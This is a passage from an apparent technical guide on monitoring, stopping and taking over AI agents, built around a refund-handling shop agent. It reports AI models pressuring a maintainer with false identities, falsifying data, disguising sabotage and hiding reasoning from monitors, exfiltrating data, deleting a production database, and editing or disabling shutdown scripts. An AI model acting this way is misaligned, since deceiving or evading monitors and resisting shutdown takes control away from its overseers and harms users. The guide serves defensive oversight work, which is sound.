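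The result rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but not one that approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones. An operator can also restrict a program without predicting its behaviour. For example, the payment service can enforce the refund cap just by adding the next payment to the day's total, a calculation that always finishes. The cap may block a valid refund. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment doesn't allow this error, but a shop can easily accept it.

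The proof does matter to an owner who lets an agent write and run its own code and relies on a scanner to stop harmful programs. No scanner can catch every harmful program without also blocking some harmless ones, so the owner still has to limit what the code can reach.

With very capable systems, the harder problem may be the contact with people that makes them useful. In AISI's most serious case, an agent that had no right to change a public software project created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve its code. The attempt failed because the maintainer refused.

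## Monitorability: making failures visible in time

Containment doesn't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it needs. The shop agent can refund the wrong order every day without reaching its cap, so the shop also needs a monitor, a person or program that watches the agent and raises an alarm. How well a monitor can work depends on choices the shop makes beforehand, starting with how it words its rules.

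### Rules that a log can settle

In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks defined a rule as monitorable after a partial run if some finite continuation would permanently settle whether the run satisfies the rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart required this for every possible partial run, which gives the widely used definition. They also showed how to generate a monitor automatically from a rule written in temporal logic. After each event, the monitor reports "true", "false" or "inconclusive". If the rule is monitorable, a "true" or "false" verdict always remains possible until one is reached.

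| Rule | Can a log prove it broken? | Can a log prove it kept? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund without a ticket | Yes, at the first refund that has no ticket | No, because the next refund may lack one | Yes |
| The agent eventually answers complaint 4,117 | No, because the answer may still come | Yes, when the agent answers | Yes |
| The agent eventually answers every complaint | No, because any missing answer may still come | No, because a new complaint may arrive | No |
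| The agent answers every complaint within 24 hours | Yes, when a complaint passes 24 hours unanswered | No, because a new complaint may arrive | Yes |

In temporal logic, the third rule is G(complaint → F answer), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". A single counterexample disproves a plain "always", and a single example proves a plain "eventually". The third rule puts an "eventually" inside an "always", so a single observation can neither prove nor disprove it.

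A deadline fixes this, but the alarm then sounds only once the agent is late. To keep the 24-hour promise, the shop should set the monitor to warn at, say, 20 hours.

The definition assumes that the monitor can observe the events a rule mentions. "Refund only goods that really broke" is useless as a monitoring rule, because the log's only evidence of the damage is the customer's description of the kettle. The definition also doesn't require the verdict to come early enough to help. If the database can delete 50 records a second and the monitor receives the log once a minute, up to 3,000 records may be gone before any alarm. For refunds, the shop can avoid this delay by checking for a ticket before the call reaches the payment service.

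### What to record

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a task from the log without asking the agent. The table lists what the shop should record and how each entry would help after a wrongful deletion.

| Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Task number, time and sequence number of every tool call | What happened in what order, and is anything missing? |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and policies | Did the trouble start with an update? |
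| The credential used, and the customer it served | Did the token cover other customers? |
| Everything the agent read, with its source | Did a message contain a hidden instruction? |
| The exact call and the tool's reply | How broad was the command, and how many records did it delete? |
| The reasoning trace, including plans the agent dropped | Why did the agent choose this command? |
| Calls that a limit refused | Had the agent tried this before? |
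| Alarms, and what employees did about them | Did anyone see a warning? |

Refused calls are easy to leave out of monitoring because they do no harm, but they can give early warning of a problem. The shop expects its agent to attempt a wrongful deletion only once in 100 days. Three refused attempts in one week would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so the shop would know that something had changed before it lost any records.

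Logging 20,000 calls a day at 10 kilobytes per entry takes about 73 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, but any owner who has to investigate an incident will want logs. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests showing users a ledger of what the agent did for them. A customer may spot an error, such as a wrong address, that employees would miss.

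### Protecting the record

The agent should have no credential that can edit or delete the log. The tools, or a program between them and the agent, should send each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries and refuses changes to old ones.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the service computes each fingerprint from the new entry *e* and the fingerprint before it:

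*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*).

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the log service could recompute all of these fingerprints, so the shop should copy the latest one to an unconnected system every hour. The intruder can then rewrite only the entries added since the last copy without leaving a mismatch.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. To find one, the shop has to compare the log with other records. If the payment service lists 20 refunds for Tuesday and the log lists 19, one refund was not logged.

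The log also contains private data, so the shop should mask card numbers, limit who can read the rest and delete old entries on a schedule. Because the log includes text from strangers, a language model that reads it is vulnerable to prompt injection. A monitoring model should therefore have no tools except the one that raises an alarm.

### Why the monitor needs its own evidence

A monitor that relies on the agent's summary of its work will fail whenever the agent is mistaken or dishonest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo does not take the low rate as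 strong evidence of good alignment, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

The shop's monitor should therefore get refunds from the payment service, deletions from the database and the customer's identity from the login system. Even when a monitor has independent data, the model's description of its actions can still mislead it. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage secretly, and the model presented a forbidden change as a small permitted test within its normal work. The monitor accepted this description even though it could see everything the model wrote and did.

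### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is also something the agent writes about itself, so it deserves similar caution. It is more useful than a summary because the agent may need it to solve the task, and a trace the agent needs can contain things that a report to the owner would leave out.

The trace matters most when the action alone is ambiguous. OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the trace, but not deliberate underperformance, which can look like a lack of ability. In the shop, a refund to the wrong person looks the same in the payment records whether the agent misread a name or obeyed a hidden instruction. The trace may show which happened, and therefore which repair is needed.

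*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) argues that monitoring a model's chain of thought depends on five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and that reasoning must be readable and reflect the computation behind the answer. The monitor must detect harmful behaviour from the reasoning, and detect more of it than it would from the model's actions alone.

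Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation. This is the hardest condition to check, because nobody can fully read that computation. A model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification, so testers plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the trace mentions it. A model may also need the extra text to compute something the words don't express, so testers alter or cut the trace and see whether the answer gets worse. The exact wording may also carry a hidden code, in which case the model should do worse when the trace is paraphrased.

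A faithful trace may not help a particular monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers give separate evidence for each property and name the monitor they used. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* that a trace can also give a monitor useful evidence without faithfully explaining the answer.

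### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of faithfulness by grading only the text of each reasoning trace. A second language model scores the trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is how easily the person who set the task could follow the text. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the text.

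One of their examples is a question in English about the length of the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

They grade only correct answers to hard problems. The model may not need the trace to solve an easy problem, and the trace from a failed attempt may be muddled simply because the problem was too hard for the model. To check the grader, they deliberately damaged good traces. Scrambling the language cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

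Five models from 2025 scored very well, with legibility from 97.3% (Qwen3 235B) to 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and coverage from 95.3% (Qwen3 235B) to 99.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The scores depend somewhat on the grader. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%.

These scores describe models that are not trying to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests against evasive models. They also advise against training on the scores, since a model might learn to please the grader instead of showing its reasoning.

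Their assumption that hard tasks force a model to show its reasoning is only partly true. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures on tasks where the model needed its reasoning trace, although it studied only harmless behaviour. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that small models were consistently less monitorable on harder test tasks.

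The method is cheap enough for the shop to use as an early warning, provided the supplier lets the shop see the raw traces. The shop could grade the traces from the same set of difficult requests after every model update and investigate any drop in the scores.

### Testing whether a monitor finds the cause

Another kind of test changes something in the agent's input and checks whether a monitor can detect the effect from the trace. Suppose testers send the shop agent a doubtful refund request, sometimes with the added line "the manager has already approved this". The agent pays 60% of the time with the line and 20% without it. A monitor reads the traces from the cases where the agent saw the line and paid, and it flags half of these payments as influenced by the line. The testers want to know how many of the payments that the line caused were detected by the monitor.

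The agent pays 60 out of 100 requests that contain the line. It might have paid 20 of these anyway, so the line caused at least 40 payments. The monitor flags 30 of the 60. If all 30 are among the 40 that the line caused, the monitor detects 75% of them. But if it flags all 20 of the others, it detects only ten of the 40, or 25%.

Fu and colleagues prove this in general. Let *p₁* be the rate of the behaviour with the change and *p₀* the rate without it, where *p₁* is the larger, and let *T* be the share of cases the monitor flags when the behaviour occurs with the change. With *R* = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*,

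max(0, (*T* + *R* − 1) / *R*) ≤ true detection ≤ min(1, *T* / *R*).

In the example, *R* is 2/3 and *T* is 1/2, so the range is 25% to 75%. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, introduced the measure that many later papers use. The measure's detection figure is the upper end of this range, so a developer could report 75% for a monitor that detects only 25%.

More runs do not narrow the range, because no run shows what the agent would have done in the same case without the line. The shop should instead test with requests that its agent always refuses without the line, because *p₀* is then zero and the range shrinks to a single value, here 50%.

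A monitor that flags every case has a perfect detection rate, so the usual score multiplies the detection rate by the share of harmless cases the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

### Training models to explain themselves

Fu and colleagues also tried to train models to write more useful traces. They built pairs of tasks with and without an added piece of evidence, an answer hint, or pressure to underperform or deceive. They then trained three small models in three ways:

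- The model imitated traces written by a copy of itself that had extra guidance to explain the role of the added text.
- The model earned rewards when its trace and its final answer agreed about the influence of the added text.
- The model wrote its own traces, and a guided copy of it corrected them word by word.

With three monitors, this gave 27 comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score based on the upper bound rose in all 27, and the one based on the lower bound rose in 26. After training with rewards, Mistral Small 3.2 improved most, from 45.8 to 76.3 on the upper score and from 36.6 to 61.6 on the lower. Some other gains were close to zero. On one type of task, the upper score rose by 12.5 points while the lower score fell by 6.2, so anyone who looked only at the upper score would have seen an improvement that may not exist.

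One test asked a model to market a privacy app that secretly collected user data, and warned that downloads would suffer if it did not promote privacy. Before training, the model rejected the deception in its trace but promoted privacy in its answer anyway. The three monitors together flagged this trace in one of 12 judgements. After training, the model's answer was still deceptive, but its traces openly connected the answer to the pressure for downloads, and the monitors flagged them every time.

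The rewards could also increase the behaviour that the training is meant to expose. The model earned four points for giving in to the pressure and saying so, but none for resisting it. On the deception tasks, this favours a model that deceives and admits it over an honest one, so a developer would have to check that deception doesn't become more common. Fu and colleagues did not test models that were trying to conceal their reasons.

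Ordinary training for correct answers can also improve traces, but unpredictably. Xiong and colleagues found that the gains depended on the training data and mostly came early. Training on mathematics raised a score between 0 and 1 by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then the score fell by 0.04. For one model, a final stage of instruction-following training raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. Better reasoning did not reliably make a model easier to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that badly specified rewards can make traces worse.

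### Monitorability of recent models

Recent models have become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, mostly because its traces are shorter, sometimes empty, and omit the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared when testers compared longer traces of equal length. It remained in a few tests because Astra's trace gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that a planted hint had influenced. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

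Astra also has more control over its traces. In one set of tests, users ask a model to follow an odd rule in its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra complied in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When one user told it to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace and still answered correctly. A model with this much control could keep incriminating thoughts out of its trace, although the tests do not show that it would.

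When testers told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, it sometimes evaded monitors that had access only to its trace. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor built for that test, which also had access to its actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger of undetected sabotage may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

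Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra hid them more clumsily.

Davies and Bearman compared what the leading developers disclose. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though the model's traces are still legible and it controls them no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro does at the same length. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its traces than Claude Mythos Preview. No developer reports on all five conditions, and their tests differ too much for a ranking. A published result may also describe a different monitor from the one in daily use. Davies and Bearman also cite evidence, including METR's 2026 review of Anthropic, that biased reasoning in a trace can mislead a monitor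 even when the model is not trying to deceive it.

New designs may reduce how much of a model's reasoning appears as text. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over many passes, and each pass gives the next one lists of numbers as well as words. If nobody could interpret those numbers, the longest chain of computation without a readable step would be 28.6 times as long as in the comparable Gemma 4 model (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*). But Engels and colleagues could replace the numbers with a few likely words per position without making the model perform worse, which cut the factor to 1.1. Monitors did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. The paper warns that this may not hold for future designs.

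The shop should therefore give its monitor both the tool calls and the trace, and avoid any safeguard that works only if the trace is accurate and complete.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the shop's monitor detects 95% of the tasks worth stopping and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. One of the 1,000 daily tasks is worth stopping, so each day brings

real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms: 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20.

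That makes about 21 alarms a day, of which about one is real. In general, if a share π of tasks is worth stopping, and the monitor has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

share of alarms that are real = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Here, only 4.5% of alarms are real. The monitor would still get an excellent score of 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93, in the tests described above. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a researcher's blog post, explains that the score deliberately leaves out how often a model misbehaves, so that researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. F1, a common measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, does depend on how often the model misbehaves. The same monitor would have an F1 of 0.96 if half of all tasks were bad, but 0.09 in the shop. An owner has to redo the calculation with their own system's failure rate.

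Reviewing 21 alarms at five minutes each takes an employee an hour and three quarters a day. The greater danger is that the employee stops looking carefully after 20 false alarms. If employees dismiss one real alarm in five, the effective detection rate falls from 95% to 76%. The shop can easily make this worse by checking every tool call instead of every task, because 2% of 20,000 calls is 400 alarms a day.

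Better detection would hardly help, since a monitor that caught every bad task would still raise 20 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000. The shop could instead add a second check that examines only the flagged tasks. If it confirmed 90% of the real problems and passed on 5% of the false alarms, employees would see about two alarms a day, nearly half of them real. But the two checks together would miss a bad task about once a week, compared with once in 20 days for the first monitor alone.

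A sensible compromise is to use the second check only where a mistake is easy to repair. On the 20 daily tasks that end in an irreversible action, the first monitor raises about two false alarms every five days, so an employee can read them all.

Simple rules should catch as many failures as possible. A program that checks for a ticket before each refund compares two records and almost never raises a false alarm. Mass deletions particularly need such a rule because they start once in 100 days. By the time the general monitor flagged one, employees would have dealt with about 2,100 other alarms. A separate alarm that sounds whenever the agent tries to touch a second customer's record would stand out.

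The shop has to measure its monitor's detection and false alarm rates itself. A week of normal traffic gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate, but real failures are too rare to measure detection, so the shop has to plant some. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted failures, its true detection rate on failures of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. The shop should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model, because a monitor that worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol's traces may miss more failures on Astra's.

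## Intervenability: stopping the system and taking over

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or program can act on it soon enough. Any intervention has to meet the same condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done.

The time available to stop a system can be very short. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

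Suppose the shop agent starts a deletion that also takes nine seconds. The alarm sounds after one second, an employee needs a minute to read it and press the stop button, and the stop takes effect a second later. By then 62 seconds have passed, and the records have been gone for 53 of them. A faster alarm could shorten the response by at most one second. If a program made the decision instead of the employee and took a tenth of a second, the deletion would stop after 2.1 seconds. About three quarters of the records would be saved if they disappear at a steady pace.

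The shop should use the slowest times it expects, since an employee who needs a minute at noon may need an hour at night. It can also allow more time to intervene by making the database wait ten minutes before running any bulk deletion. If the alarm sounds when the agent requests the deletion, an employee who needs a minute has almost nine minutes to spare.

Even a very fast halt might not have helped PocketOS. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single call to the cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups. The agent had nothing left to do after sending that call, so only the provider could have refused, delayed or cancelled the deletion.

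### The safe state

Before building a stop control, engineers have to decide what state the system should be in after it stops. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Uncertain states count as unsafe. If the shop has switched off its agent but nobody knows whether the last refund went through, the system is not in a safe state.

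For the shop, a safe state might mean that no command is still running, no refund or deletion is half finished, and every open task is on a list for employees. The shop can group related database commands into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so a stop partway through leaves the records as they were. It can't include the customer's bank in such a transaction, so after every stop it has to check the status of refunds with the payment service.

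### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms. These categories have fairly close equivalents for software agents.

| Category | Machine | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately. | All the agent's credentials become invalid and its program ends, whatever it was doing. |
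| 1 | The machine stops in a controlled way, and then the power goes off. | Separate software completes or cancels the current action, and then withdraws the credentials and ends the program. |
| 2 | The machine stops in a controlled way and keeps its power. | The agent pauses but keeps its memory and credentials. |

The right category depends on a risk assessment, as Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains. A category 0 stop is the fastest, but it can cause harm if the machine is holding something up. *Stop Category*, a guide by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for emergency stops, probably because a machine that keeps its power can start moving again. A paused agent with valid credentials can also start acting again, so pausing suits a doubtful task better than a dangerous one.

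Category 1 is probably the best default for the shop, but the software should switch to category 0 if the controlled stop hasn't finished within, say, two seconds.

Software also allows partial interventions. One is throttling, which slows the agent down. At 20,000 calls a day, the shop agent makes about 14 a minute, so limiting it to one a minute gives employees 14 times as long to stop a run of false emails. Throttling does not prevent a deletion that needs only one call. Another option is isolation, which cuts off some of the agent's tools. The agent might lose access to the database and the payment service but still be able to tell customers that an employee will reply. Starting with these milder steps makes employees more willing to intervene early, before they are sure that anything is wrong.

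### A stop control outside the agent's reach

An employee who types "stop" into the agent's conversation can stop it only if the agent reads the message and complies. The agent itself may have failed, so the stop program has to act on the surrounding software and the agent's credentials. The agent must not have permission to change the stop program, its settings or its connection.

The shop's tokens for each task last 15 minutes. If the stop button only prevents the login system from issuing new ones, the agent can keep working on open tasks for up to 15 minutes. The database and the payment service must therefore check on every call whether the token is still valid. The stop must also cover any other agents this one has started, as OpenAI recommends, and any jobs it has scheduled.

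ISO/IEC describe an "out of control state", in which a system cannot receive or carry out instructions, for example because communication has broken down. The shop can guard against a broken connection by giving the agent permission to work that expires unless the stop control renews it every five seconds. If the database rejects commands without current permission, the agent loses access within five seconds of losing contact.

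If the shop cannot stop the agent, someone else may need to. OpenAI suggests the company that runs the agent's software and the operator of the data centre. This means more people could stop the agent wrongly. It also raises privacy problems, because these outsiders need to know roughly what the agent is doing.

Stopping an agent can leave its commitments unmet. In OpenAI's example, an agent arranging a meeting for five people is stopped after sending two invitations. OpenAI proposes preparing a script before the agent starts, to tell the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. The shop could likewise prepare a message for every customer with an open request. Such fallbacks get harder to prepare as tasks get longer, and some might need an agent of their own.

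### Handing over control

Stopping the agent leaves its work unfinished, so somebody usually has to take over. TS 8200 divides this transfer into two parts. One controller releases its control points (the places where someone can act on the system), and another takes them over. At this stage, the new controller can act on the system but has not yet done so.

The order of the steps in a handover matters. If an employee starts to pay a refund while the agent still has a valid token, the customer may receive the money twice. If the agent gives up the task before anyone has accepted it, the customer may wait for days. The shop could withdraw the token first, then keep the task on a list that a named employee is responsible for until someone confirms that they have taken it.

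ISO/IEC tell designers to consider how much time and other resources a transfer takes, and to allow for uncertainty on both sides. In the shop, the employee who takes over must first read the open tasks. If a task stays open for 20 minutes on average, about 14 are open whenever the agent stops. An employee who needs two minutes to understand each one will take almost half an hour to learn all 14 customers' cases.

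Stopping the agent also means that people have to do its work. An employee who takes six minutes per task can complete 80 in an eight-hour day, so replacing the agent completely would take 12 or 13 people. OpenAI gives a similar example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot normally fails 1% of the time. A few employees can handle those failures, but a fault that stops every chatbot at once halts the company's lending. The shop could avoid a similar halt by planning to handle only urgent requests after a stop and telling other customers to expect a delay.

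### Automatic intervention

Some harms happen too quickly for a person to take over. In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times over the radio to pull up. The instructor had detected the danger and decided what to do in time, but he could act only through the student. During the third call, an automatic system took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

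That system is an example of run-time assurance, which means checking and correcting a system's behaviour while it operates. One common design is the Simplex architecture.

1. A primary controller proposes a command. It can be a person, a neural network or any other controller that engineers cannot fully verify.
2. A monitor checks whether a simpler backup controller could still keep the system safe if it had to take over.
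3. If it could, a switch lets the command through.
4. If the system is about to reach a point where the backup could no longer help, the switch gives control to the backup.

The second step is the important one, because a system can be doomed before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no controller can now prevent it from doing so. If the car travels at speed *v*, can brake at rate *a* and needs time τ before it starts braking, it is safe only while its distance from the wall is at least

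*v*τ + *v*² / (2*a*).

The car, travelling at 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres per second) and braking at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 125 metres to stop. A one-second delay raises this to about 170 metres. The monitor has to act at that distance, even if the car still looks safe.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns this approach into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. The designer sets an outer bound that the system must never cross and an inner threshold that triggers the recovery. The gap between them must be large enough to allow for every delay, from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

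The shop can calculate the threshold. Suppose it wanted to keep refunds below $2,000 a day with a monitor instead of a hard cap at the payment service. An agent that used all of its 14 calls a minute for $50 refunds would pay out about $700 a minute. If the automatic stop takes 30 seconds in all, another $350 could go out, so the monitor must act when the day's total reaches $1,650. An employee who took ten minutes to stop the agent would need a margin of $7,000, which is more than the daily limit.

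A lower threshold causes more false alarms. If refunds are independent and average 20 a day, an honest agent would reach $1,650 once or twice a year, which the shop could easily tolerate. ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance. Designers should also prevent rapid switching between the two controllers. The shop can do this most simply by keeping the agent off until an employee releases it.

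The method works only within its coverage, which ASTM defines as the situations in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the shop can detect bad refunds and bad emails but can automatically block only refunds and deletions, the method covers only refunds.

Run-time assurance suits learned models because engineers don't have to verify the model itself. According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the check when the controller changes. Avoiding repeated checks would be a great advantage for a shop whose supplier keeps replacing the model. But the guarantee depends on an accurate description of how the system behaves, and both works warn against using a safety mechanism to excuse a poor primary controller.

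### The ground-collision system and its record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, saved the student. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

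Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014 (*Auto GCAS*), while the Air Force Research Laboratory gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because the pages were written at different times.

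These counts are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, though a few of the pilots might have recovered on their own. They don't show how often it failed to prevent a crash. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such accidents, but this is a developer's figure for what it can do, and a dozen saves are far too few to confirm it.

The designers also had to keep the system from interfering with normal flying. F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon lose patience with an autopilot that kept pulling them up. Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots can also override it.

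Deciding when to intervene is easier for Auto GCAS than for a monitor of the shop agent, because the ground stays where the map shows it and almost any aircraft about to hit it should pull up. The shop has a similarly clear boundary for deletions, since the agent should never touch a second customer's records. It has no such boundary for undeserved refunds, so an automatic stop can limit the total refunded but cannot pick out the bad refunds.

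### The off-switch game

A capable agent might try to get round the stop control, even though the control described so far doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent that has stopped cannot finish its task, so avoiding a stop can be a useful step towards almost any goal, even for an agent with no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a rational machine would not disable its off switch.

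In their game, a robot is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her control, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot is considering whether to merge two customer accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Merging them is worth +10 to the human if they do and −20 if they don't, and the robot puts the chances at 0.6 and 0.4. Its three options have these expected values:

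act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

defer to a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the human allows the merger only when it is good, so her decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

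Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability ε, whichever kind of case it is, deferring is worth

6(1 − ε) − 8ε = 6 − 14ε.

At an error rate of 30%, this is 1.8, so the robot still defers. At 45% it is −0.3, so the robot does better by switching itself off. The better choice changes at about 43%.

In this example, a poor judge makes the robot too cautious, because acting alone has a negative expected value. The danger arises when the robot is more confident.

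| Chance that the merger is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | The robot stops deferring when the judge's error rate exceeds | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without permission |

When the robot is 99% confident, it bypasses a human who is right 97% of the time. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. But the robot also bypasses the human when its confidence is mistaken, and in earlier tests, agents were badly overconfident on customer-service tasks.

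The fixed error rate is a simplification, because in the original model the human errs less often when more is at stake. With a moderate amount of error, she might wrongly block the good merger 27% of the time but allow the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth 3.4 in the first example.

Later work has changed the model in other ways. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences, and the robot then chooses what to do. This model also allows for people with limited reasoning ability.

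The game gives designers a good goal, which is an agent that treats being stopped as evidence that it was wrong. It is much less informative about today's language models, because the result requires an agent built to maximise a particular person's welfare under well-calibrated uncertainty, and nobody has built them that way. The robot's incentive to accept a stop also fades as it learns more about what the person wants, because once it is certain, it gains nothing from asking.

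### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns from experience could learn to avoid interruptions, even if nobody intended it to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its owner prefers. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so outdoor work brings only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

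Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own behaviour, instead of as an event in its surroundings. It also uses a learning method that leaves these overrides out when estimating how good an action is.

Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, show the difference. Both estimate the value of going outside by adding the reward for that step to the value of what comes next. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, which is a forced shutdown half the time, so its estimate settles at 0.5. Q-learning uses the best action available next, which is carrying a box, so its estimate settles at 1 and the robot keeps going outside. (These figures leave out later rewards.) Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

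A safely interruptible agent is defined as one that eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This removes a learned reason to avoid the stop button but, unlike uncertainty in the off-switch game, doesn't give the agent a reason to protect it. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can keep trying every action in every situation, and that early interruptions aren't frequent enough to prevent this. An agent built on a language model can't meet these conditions in a real shop. Its training text may also have described shutdown, and the agent could infer that a stop would prevent it from finishing its task, even if it had never been stopped before.

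### How language models respond to shutdown

Researchers have tested whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down. In a typical test, a model works through a series of tasks and learns partway through that a script is about to shut it down. Many models let the script run, but some have edited or disabled it to finish the tasks, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. How often models interfere differs greatly between models and can change with the wording of the instruction or its place in the prompt.

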